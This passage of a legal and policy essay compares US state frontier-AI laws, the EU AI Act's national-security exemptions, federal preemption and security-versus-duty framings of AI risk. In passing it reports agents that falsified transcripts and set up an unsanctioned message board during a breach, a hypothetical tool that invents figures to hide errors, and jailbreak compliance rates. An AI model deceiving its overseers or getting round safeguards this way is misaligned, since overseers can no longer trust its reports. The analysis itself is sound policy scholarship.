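The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face may not have counted either. Nobody was hurt, and no published account puts the damage near $1 billion. That leaves the category for a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A state lawyer could argue that the agents' unsanctioned message board and falsified transcript passages were deception. OpenAI could answer that the agents were attacking a test, not hiding from their developer, and that the theft of four code repositories does not show a risk of mass casualties.

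The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that skips its report faces no fine under it. A large developer also violates the law if it breaks its own framework, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less in it.

The statute lets employees sue over retaliation but gives victims no right to sue. A Californian who has lost money might still try suing under the state's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs base a claim on a breach of another statute.

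When a developer publishes the documents the statute requires, it may remove whatever is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or "the national security of the United States". It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the security concern allows, and keep the full version for five years. The developer can make these redactions without asking any official first, which it cannot do under the state secrets privilege.

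The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this among the exemptions that legislators added by amendment.

The contract exemption is easy to miss because it is in the bill's closing provisions, outside the chapter that contains the duties. The act does not apply wherever it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" that a developer has signed with a federal body. The clause does not mention security, so a contract with the Department of Agriculture could trigger it as easily as one with the Department of War. The California Legislature did not define "strictly", but on an ordinary reading the exemption applies only when the developer cannot obey both the law and the contract.

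### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois adopted California's template, including its 10^26 threshold, its $500 million revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. They require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Only the attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws expressly rule out a private right of action.

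Amendments removed the strongest duty from New York's law. Lawmakers passed the original bill in June 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) described it as requiring developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor then negotiated changes and signed them in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no such requirement. It does create an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, and it bars large developers from operating a model in the state without registering with that office.

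Unlike the other two states' laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315, requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies this as the most significant difference between the three laws. The duty to publish a framework also starts only in 2028. The auditor may see unredacted documents, so an outsider can check what a redaction hides without publishing it. To protect national security, among other interests, the developer can make the auditor read the documents on its premises and can forbid note-taking.

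Both states' laws include California's redaction clause and its exclusion for lawful federal activity, but neither has the federal contract carve-out. All three laws also provide that their duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The cyclist therefore keeps her negligence claim, and she may be able to use a developer's published framework as evidence of the care it thought necessary.

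### The exemptions side by side

| Law | Words of the exemption | What triggers it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | The purpose of the sale or use | All duties, if the system also has a civilian purpose |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(2) | "related to the protection of its national security interests" | A state's choice not to apply the treaty | International human rights law |
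| Council of Europe convention, Article 3(4) | "Matters relating to national defence" | The subject matter | Nothing under the convention |
| California, New York and Illinois: redaction | "the national security of the United States" | The developer's view that it needs to withhold something | A duty to explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years |
| California, New York and Illinois: definition of risk | "lawful activity of the federal government" | Who is acting, and whether lawfully | Risks from the same model in other hands |
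| California only: contracts | "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" | A federal contract that the developer cannot obey together with the act | Every duty that the contract leaves possible |

### One model, two kinds of customer

Suppose a developer has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It sells the model to hospitals in France and California, and supplies it to the French defence ministry and the US Department of War.

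In the EU, the developer owes the full set of model duties because its hospital sales put the model on the civilian market and the model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold thirtyfold. Military use, however widespread, does not change this. Under Recital 24 of the Act, which explains the text but is not binding, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes likewise stays within the Act.

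The exemption removes only the duties attached to the ministry's own use. If the ministry builds a tool on the model to move spare parts between bases, the tool has an exclusively military purpose and the Act does not apply to it. If the ministry later lends the tool to civilian flood-relief teams, the exemption ends for that use, and under the recital, whoever uses it that way should bring it into compliance.

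It is less clear whether the exemption covers a fault that first appears in the ministry's tool. Suppose the tool begins inventing stock figures to cover its mistakes because of a fault in the underlying model. The better reading is probably that this fault belongs in the developer's risk assessment, because French hospitals rely on the same model. The developer might claim that it has nothing to report because the incident happened in an exempt use. Even if it does report the fault, it might have to leave out how the ministry found it.

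It is also unclear whether the military exemption covers a model that the developer trained only for the ministry, since the exemption refers to "AI systems" and the Act regulates models separately. In that case, France would probably rely on the sentence protecting member states' powers over national security.

California's duties apply to the developer and the model, with no exemption for military purposes, so the developer's framework and published reports must cover a model regardless of who buys it. The developer's risk assessments may leave out the US federal government's lawful use of the model, including use by the Department of War, but they must still cover use by other governments, such as by a French ministry.

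The Department of War's contract could remove more of the developer's duties under SB 53. An "any lawful use" clause does not conflict with the statute by itself, since the statute doesn't restrict what customers do. But the developer's framework may promise never to supply a model without a certain safeguard against cyberattacks. If the contract requires a version without that safeguard, the developer cannot keep both promises, and California can no longer fine it for breaking its framework in that sale. A federal agency and a developer could thus agree to remove a state safety duty, but only for that customer. The full framework would still cover the version sold to hospitals.

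In New York and Illinois, the same developer would have to argue that federal supremacy protects it. That argument would have some support, because in 1956 the Supreme Court stopped Arkansas from requiring a contractor building on an Air Force base to hold a state licence. However, a court might see a fine over a published safety promise as a smaller intrusion than a licence requirement.

If France ratifies the Council of Europe convention, the treaty will not cover the ministry's defence work but will require France to address risks from the hospitals' use of AI. The cyclist would not receive compensation for her injuries under any of these laws, whichever customer's use caused them.

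### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can displace the three states' laws, because the US Constitution makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. A federal statute can displace them expressly. Without an express clause, courts may still find a state law displaced because Congress has taken over the whole field, because a company cannot obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs a federal objective.

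A federal rule that gives companies a choice can block lawsuits over the option they chose. In 1984 federal regulators let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked an injured driver's claim that her car should have had an airbag, because the regulators had deliberately sought a mix of restraints. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the court allowed a lawsuit over a boat engine with no propeller guard, although the Coast Guard had studied guards and declined to require them.

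A deliberate choice in a binding regulation can defeat a tort claim, but a decision not to regulate usually can't. Federal policy on frontier models in 2026 looks more like the Coast Guard's decision not to regulate, since the June executive order only encourages developers to give the government early access.

Foreign policy is another possible ground for overriding state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that forced insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements the President had made with European governments. A president who signed an AI agreement with China might try that argument against SB 53. Wanting to stay ahead of China is not an agreement, though, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the court refused to let a presidential memorandum alone override state law.

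### The federal effort against state AI laws

The Trump administration spent most of 2026 trying to displace state AI laws without an act of Congress. The Senate had already voted 99 to 1, on 1 July 2025, to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill.

Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a litigation task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the steps that followed. The order did not suspend any state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that before a state law can be blocked, the Commerce Department must refer it, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction.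 In November 2026 the Justice Department merged the task force into its new Super Intelligence Task Force, which also coordinates its own civil lawsuits over AI, according to National Law Review.

The first target was Colorado's 2024 act, which required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI. It was the only state AI law that the executive order criticised by name, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit later that month. The intervention was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

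An assistant attorney general, quoted in FindKnowDo's *DOJ Seeks to Block Colorado AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, said that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security". But according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the government's complaint alleged that the law breached the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination. A court would therefore have had to decide a question about race and sex discrimination, rather than the security argument made in the publicity.

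On 14 May, before any judge had ruled on the lawsuits, Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the act that drops the duty of reasonable care and is based on giving people notice instead. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, although Colorado politicians were already trying to amend and delay the act.

In Utah, the administration defeated a state AI bill with a letter. The bill, proposed by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans for frontier AI and let whistleblowers sue. The White House wrote to a state senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

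The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, tried a third method. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That language describes an existing doctrine but does not identify a federal scheme for frontier models that such a law would conflict with. A policy statement also does not bind courts as a regulation can. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the commission would bring about a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

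Congress could settle the matter by passing a federal law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have displaced state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) cites a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose a three-year freeze, predicting that technology companies would use it in court against state laws.

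The pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the core of the three state laws. It would not affect generally applicable law.

That saving matters to the cyclist because, without it, a developer could argue that a negligence verdict imposes an "obligation". The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), holding that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices also barred injured patients' negligence claims, because a jury verdict imposes a requirement too. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the clause into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January 2027.

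### Whether strategic competition justifies one lighter federal rule

The industry has a reasonable argument for federal preemption of state AI laws. A model trained in one state reaches users in all fifty, so the strictest state can end up regulating the whole country. Only the federal government has the classified information needed to judge what disclosure would help a rival. Each additional set of rules also takes up engineers' time. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035.

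The estimate can't support the strategic claim because it measures the federal budget, not the lead over China or how much state safety laws would reduce that lead. About $561 billion of the estimate is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and it rests on the group's own assumptions.

The three laws seem to delay the release of frontier models very little. California lets developers publish their reports on the day of release, and incident reports come after the event. Apart from registration in New York and Illinois, none of the laws makes a developer wait for an official before releasing a model. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor will satisfy most of the requirements that differ between them. The risk assessments do take work, but large developers had already begun publishing frameworks voluntarily. If a company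 has to delay a model because its own framework requires it, the delay comes from a commitment the company chose to make.

Conflicting laws are a stronger argument in other areas, such as online safety. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from the trade group's head, Matt Schruers, that some online safety laws require age checks and also restrict the personal information that could prove a user's age. A company can't easily satisfy both requirements, which is a reason for Congress to resolve the contradiction. But this conflict has little to do with whether a developer should report a loss of control.

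The concern that disclosure could expose sensitive information has some merit, but the state laws already address much of it by allowing redactions and confidential reporting. If redactions prove inadequate, Congress could require federal review of what developers publish and leave their other duties in place.

A single national standard does not have to be lenient. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 would be too weak as a national standard, partly because it gives no agency the power to set binding standards as the technology changes. For nuclear power, Kierans and colleagues write, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability for accidents at the insurance available to it and in exchange ensured that victims would be paid quickly. Companies that say a strategic industry needs lighter rules could offer the public a similar exchange.

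Supporters of state laws reply that the federal rule may never arrive. When Illinois's governor signed his state's law, he blamed Congress and the president for refusing to pass one like it, according to the Daily Herald. The record so far supports him. The 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count, which makes a stricter bill more likely to reach a vote. It would still need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. If a law suspended state rules before federal ones were in place, developers could be bound by neither. Fiefia told the same panel as Schruers that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

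Preempting state law early would also weaken the pressure for a federal rule. Companies want Congress to act because fifty state legislatures might pass their own laws, and once a federal statute removes that risk, companies have much less reason to accept new duties.

The reply is a strong objection to a freeze but a weak one to a floor, because a floor leaves no gap. State laws could also accommodate a federal rule without preemption. California lets its emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard, including one in a guidance document. A developer that chose this option and then ignored the federal guidance would be breaking state law. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

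Under a federal floor, courts would still have to decide which law is more protective. A state law that requires reports within 72 hours but no audits would be stricter on reporting and looser on audits than a federal law that requires audits and allows 15 days to report. Courts could compare the laws duty by duty, which would preserve most of the state rules, or as a whole, which would make the outcome hard to predict. Schruers's members would keep something close to the present arrangement under the first approach but face years of litigation under the second.

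## How security-based and duty-based accounts of AI risk differ

Many of the people arguing over a national standard also disagree about what kind of problem AI risk is. Duty-based accounts treat it as harm that developers have a duty to prevent, owed to identifiable people or to the public. Security-based accounts treat it as a matter of the state's safety and strategic position, for the state to weigh. Neither account is a legal rule, but the choice between them affects which facts people collect, which officials get involved and what counts as fixing the problem.

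### One attack on hospitals, seen both ways

Suppose a criminal gang wants to extort money from hospitals. Its members are unskilled hackers, so they ask a developer's model for help and claim to be professional security testers. The model finds a flaw in the records software that 30 hospitals share and writes code to exploit it. The hospitals lose access to their records for nine days. An ambulance carrying a woman with a stroke has to drive to a more distant hospital, and because of the delay she loses the ability to speak. The developer's staff already knew that the model would help anyone who claimed to be a security tester, and had scheduled a fix for the next version.

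| | Duty-based framing | Security-based framing |
|---|---|---|
| Whose harm counts | The woman, the other patients and the hospitals, each with a separate complaint | The country, because its health system is open to attack |
| To whom the developer answers | The people it injured, usually in court | A government agency |
| Who sets acceptable risk | Legislators, regulators, judges and juries | Security officials, partly on classified intelligence |
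| What evidence the public sees | The staff's test reports, if the case gets far enough | Perhaps a warning to other hospitals |
| What remedy follows | Compensation, and possibly an order to fix the model | Containing the attack, closing the flaw and pursuing the gang |
| What it leaves out | Harm that nobody can trace or sue over, and threats that have not yet injured anyone | The woman's own losses, and harms too small to worry a state |

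The woman's complaint doesn't depend on whether the attack weakened her country. But security officials in the developer's own country might have had little reason to act if the gang had attacked hospitals abroad.

An agency can act before anyone is hurt and warn other hospitals within hours, whereas a court may take years. But the agency may also want the developer's models for its own work, which gives it a reason to be lenient that an injured person's lawyer doesn't have.

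Officials would be right to keep the software flaw secret until all 30 hospitals had fixed it. After that, this reason for secrecy would no longer apply, and it never applied to the emails in which managers decided to delay the fix. A duty-based account can miss security threats. If a foreign intelligence service had been probing the same software, a court hearing the woman's claim would probably never learn of it.

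### How a risk becomes a security matter

Scholars of international relations call the move from ordinary politics to security politics "securitisation". In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that calling something a security threat is an action, much as making a promise is. A speaker, usually an official, claims that something threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state, and that ordinary procedures can't deal with it. If the claim succeeds, the official can do what the rules would normally forbid. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes the results as emergency responses outside the control of the legal and political system.

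An official can't securitise AI alone, because an audience has to accept the claim. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) explains that the theory's founders named three conditions that make acceptance more likely: the speaker uses the familiar language of survival and urgency, the speaker has authority, and the threat itself has features that help the case. An official can persuade people of an imaginary danger or fail to persuade them of a real one, so showing that somebody has securitised AI doesn't show that the danger is small.

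Stritzel complains that the founders of securitization theory never made clear which audience matters, or when it counts as persuaded. For AI developers, the law answers much of this, because each security instrument requires the state to persuade a particular audience. Preemption usually requires persuading Congress, a secrecy claim requires persuading a judge, and an "any lawful use" clause requires persuading only the developer. The minister in the cyclist's case had not persuaded Congress, a judge or the developer.

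Security language can describe threats or risks. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) drew this distinction in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, which analysed 25 American texts on AI. Talk of threats involves an enemy and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy, while talk of risks involves conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions and safety margins. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times. Of the passages the researchers coded in it, 10.7% concerned militarisation and 3.3% concerned regulation, compared with 1.6% and 20.3% in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The two documents had different purposes, but they show that an official can invoke national security and still propose fairly ordinary regulation.

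### The case for treating AI as a security problem

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the fullest case for the security framing in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company that sold to the Pentagon. They compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology because AI also adds to a nation's power and could kill on a large scale. They see three threats: rival states, terrorists and other rogue actors, and AI systems that escape human control.

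Hendrycks and colleagues first argue that governments already see AI as a route to military dominance, so voluntary pauses by companies won't stop the race. Fear of what its rivals would do might restrain a government. If one state loses control of a very capable system, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have reason to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think that careful governments could keep it stable.

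Their second argument concerns people like the hospital gang. They want states to keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors, much as states control uranium, by tracking advanced chips, protecting models from theft, and giving companies incentives to detect and block malicious use. A court can order the developer to compensate the stroke patient, but it can't trace smuggled chips or stop spies from stealing a model, and damages don't deter a foreign army.

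The security framing may also bring in agencies that would otherwise have no reason to act. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) summarises an Australian study in which 64 experts assessed five national-scale AI threats. They estimated a 40–50% chance that, within five years, AI would give more people access to dangerous capabilities and so cause a disaster killing more than nine people or costing more than $20 million. Depending on the threat, 78–93% of them called the government's measures inadequate. Medical devices and aircraft have regulators, but no Australian body was responsible for general-purpose AI, and the article argues that the national security community should take it on. The percentages are expert judgements, not based on past events, and are harder to verify than the gap in responsibility.

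*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes what such an agency could do. Before release, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that its model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. In the hospital case, the developer would probably have claimed that its model couldn't help an unskilled user break into real systems. The attack would disprove this, and the developer would have to notify the agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate containment, study the model and require every relevant developer to make improvements, whereas a judge in the woman's lawsuit could bind only the company being sued.

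These powers are useful, but not all of them need a security justification. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that reporting duties are routine for drugs and aviation, which nobody treats as emergencies. Three American states have already required incident reports from AI developers through ordinary legislation. Ortega himself borrows much of his scheme from the regulation of aviation and nuclear power. His scheme covers only extreme threats to national security, so it would not cover the dropped drug warning that injured the cyclist, and it provides no compensation for the stroke patient. Access to classified intelligence depends more on a security justification, as does political permission for the most intrusive proposals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think securitisation would probably have to come before the government could register, monitor and control every AI system above some level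 of capability.

Security policy can also protect strangers by accident. If Washington made developers guard their models against Chinese spies, the models would also be harder for criminal gangs to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give this example and conclude that the effect of securitisation depends mainly on how officials define the threat and what measures they choose. Officials who fear the technology itself may adopt rules that protect everyone, while those who mostly fear losing to a rival are more likely to remove such rules.

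### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that talk of an arms race has let AI companies decide how much danger everyone else must accept. The two, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped invent modern risk analysis during a real arms race. He held that in a democracy, experts estimate how likely a system is to fail and the consequences of failure, and the public's representatives decide how much of that risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable.

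Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that the companies' safety frameworks rarely commit them to a measurable level of safety. Engineers in other industries rate a safety system by how often it fails when needed. On the scale that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, the lowest rating allows failure between 1% and 10% of the time, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. If a developer's filter misses 5% of requests for help with hacking, and a gang words its request 50 different ways, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, assuming each attempt is independent. With a filter that fails 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 0.5%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figures would be higher. A measurable commitment is harder for developers to keep, but the public can't consent to a level of risk that nobody has stated.

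Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On what he called an individual scale, disabling one patient for a year is worse than disabling 365 patients for a day each, because each further day harms the same person more than the last. On a societal scale, which simply adds up the days, the two are equally bad. Starr thought that autocracies and militaries relied too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies mixed both scales. Khlaaf and Myers West see American AI policy moving towards the autocratic pattern.

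That contrast is too simple for the hospital case. Engineers now use "individual risk" to mean one person's yearly chance of dying, and "societal risk" to mean the chance of an event that kills many people. Suppose the 30 hospitals serve two million people, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance of an attack that kills 20 of them. Each resident's risk is one in a million a year, a hundredth of the upper limit Starr recommended for nuclear power. A regulator who looked only at individual risk might do nothing, but a measure of societal risk would show the much more alarming one-in-ten chance of 20 deaths in a single attack. Security officials may therefore protect hospital patients better than a regulator who considers each patient separately.

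In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West called many claims about dangerous capabilities speculative and said that the networks behind current models couldn't solve tasks unlike their training data. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face weakens their case that the dangers are speculative, but it strengthens their argument that developers shouldn't decide how much danger is acceptable.

### The race argument

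David Sacks has warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead. This is a short version of the race argument, according to which the country with the best AI will be safer and rules slow developers down, so removing rules makes the country safer even if some accidents follow. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts its goal of national security but asks whether deregulation would achieve it, and he rejects all three of the assumptions he identifies behind the belief.

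Abiri disputes the assumption that a lead in AI lasts. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up safeguards permanently for such a short-lived advantage. He also disputes the assumption that rules slow innovation, but his evidence here is less direct. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, which a review found generally had small effects on competitiveness. AI rules could have different effects, although the three state laws seem to cause very little delay.

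The third assumption is that a country gains more security from being ahead in AI than it loses by dropping safeguards. Abiri argues that deregulation would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, spread the ability to make biological weapons after that, and eventually lead companies to deploy systems they can't control. Easier cyberattacks would directly help the hospital gang. An American lead over China would not protect the 30 hospitals if it came from releasing models that help anyone who claims to be a security tester. And if China responded by dropping its own safeguards, both countries' hospitals would be easier to attack.

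Supporters of the race argument would object that the first country to build AI far better than humans could gain a permanent advantage, and that even a serious attack on hospitals would matter little by comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they conclude that racing for dominance is itself dangerous because it gives rivals more reason to sabotage the country that tries it. Their paper therefore gives little support to an official who wants to free developers from safety duties in order to win the race.

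### What each argument assumes about rivals

Suppose that fixing the security-tester loophole before release would have taken two weeks, or 5% to 8% of the six to nine months that Sacks claimed. If AI's benefits are gradual, the country loses two weeks of being slightly further ahead. The delay is decisive only if the race has a finish line and the rival would have crossed it within those two weeks. An official who relies on the race argument should be able to say which situation the country is in.

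Abiri's figures on the shrinking gap can support either side. Abiri argues that no lead lasts long when two countries are nearly level, but a short delay is then also more likely to change who is ahead. Which consideration matters more depends again on whether there is a finish line, which the figures can't settle. They also measure the gap in test performance, not in time, and end in early 2025, so they don't contradict Sacks's estimate for 2026.

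The rival's intentions matter as well as its speed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that the race story may misrepresent China's priorities, and notes that some of the people telling it want government contracts or looser rules. It quotes Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If China isn't racing towards the same goal, slowing down costs the United States less. Even if it is, the race argument justifies removing only duties that cause delay, and a duty to compensate the stroke patient afterwards causes hardly any.

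Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage, which works only if each country can find and damage its rival's most dangerous project. If China could hide a data centre or protect it well enough, the threat of sabotage would fail. Khlaaf and Myers West also rely on a claim about rivals when they argue that unreliable military AI would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. But their view about who should set the acceptable level of risk would hold even if the United States had no rivals.

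Duty-based arguments depend less on what rivals do, but they still depend on it in part. The developer owed the patient reasonable care whatever China was doing, but the availability of Chinese models could bear on whether the developer's conduct caused the harm. If the gang could have downloaded an equally capable Chinese model for free, the developer would argue that the attack would have happened anyway. A court would want evidence that the gang knew of the other model, would have used it and would have succeeded with it. The same facts matter to a security official, because restricting American models does less good if criminals can easily switch to foreign ones.

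### The renaming of the British and American institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain did so first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February, three days after Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Politico presented the change in a headline as Britain dancing to Vance's tune. The timing fits that reading but doesn't prove it, and British ministers said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications.

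The government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute continued to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The hospitals in the example would get at least as much official attention as before, but a job applicant rejected by a biased model would get less.

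The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet the new centre's work was largely about national security. It would test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, assess foreign systems, and help to protect American companies from burdensome regulation by other governments. In September 2025 it published tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The results are useful to a hospital choosing a model, but they also suited a government that wanted customers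 to buy American models.

The institutes could not block a release or compensate a victim before 2025, and they still cannot. They have worked largely through voluntary agreements with developers, so renaming them removed no company's legal duties. The change is more likely to affect evidence. A plaintiff trying to show that a developer ignored a known risk has a stronger case if a government institute has measured that risk, and after 2025 neither institute was likely to measure bias.

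### Whether framing changes public support for regulation

No published experiment appears to have tested whether describing AI as a security problem, or as a race with a rival, changes how much regulation people want. The closest is an experiment in a survey of 2,000 American adults, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how some respondents read one of three short articles, assigned at random. One quoted a security official who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

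Respondents then said whether the country should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. Most of the messages made little difference, but the warning attributed to Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The official's call to stay ahead had no clear effect. The experiment included no questions about rules for developers, and it took place in 2018, years before most people had used a chatbot.

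Polls from 2026 suggest that many Americans want both leadership and rules. In a June survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters in an April survey, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, found that mandatory safety standards had more support than every alternative. The institute campaigns for such standards, so there is reason to be cautious about the poll's wording.

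These polls can't measure the effect of framing, because they don't compare randomly chosen groups who saw different wordings. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ran a randomized experiment in seven countries, but it varied the design of the regulation rather than the framing. On average, respondents favoured safety over innovation and government authority over private authority, including for military AI. A rival's behaviour does seem to matter for weapons. Gallup found that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons depended on other nations developing them first.

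Security professionals are no more comfortable with the AI race than voters are. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology in September 2026, reports a survey of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Most put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. People who agree to answer 70 questions about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

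## Whether government priorities release a developer from its moral duties

Suppose the polls came out the other way, and most voters wanted to prioritise staying ahead of China over safety. The company in the cyclist's case could then say that it released its model on schedule because the country wanted speed. This moral defence would need a good argument, but not a statute or contract. Four arguments are available, and each works better against some of a developer's duties than against others.

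### Harming, warning and refusing

The duty not to cause harm requires a developer to take reasonable care that its own model doesn't injure people. It can't require more, because a company that had to guarantee no injuries could never sell a car or a drug. The duty to warn requires the developer to tell people about dangers it knows of that they can't discover themselves, or to tell someone who can protect them. The duty to refuse requires it to stay out of a seriously wrongful project, even if its model would work as promised.

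The company in the cyclist's case breached the duty not to cause harm when it released a model after its own testers had seen it leave out drug warnings. If it also kept the fault from the hospitals, it breached the duty to warn, and one email could have prompted a pharmacist to check the leaflets. The duty to refuse did not apply, because there is nothing wrong with helping hospitals write discharge instructions.

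### Elected governments have the authority to set risk

1. Any policy on AI exposes people to some risk, and somebody has to decide how much everyone should accept.
2. In a democracy, the elected government has the authority to decide this, and a company does not.
3. The government has decided to accept more risk to keep its lead over a rival.
4. Therefore, a developer that acts on the government's decision wrongs nobody.

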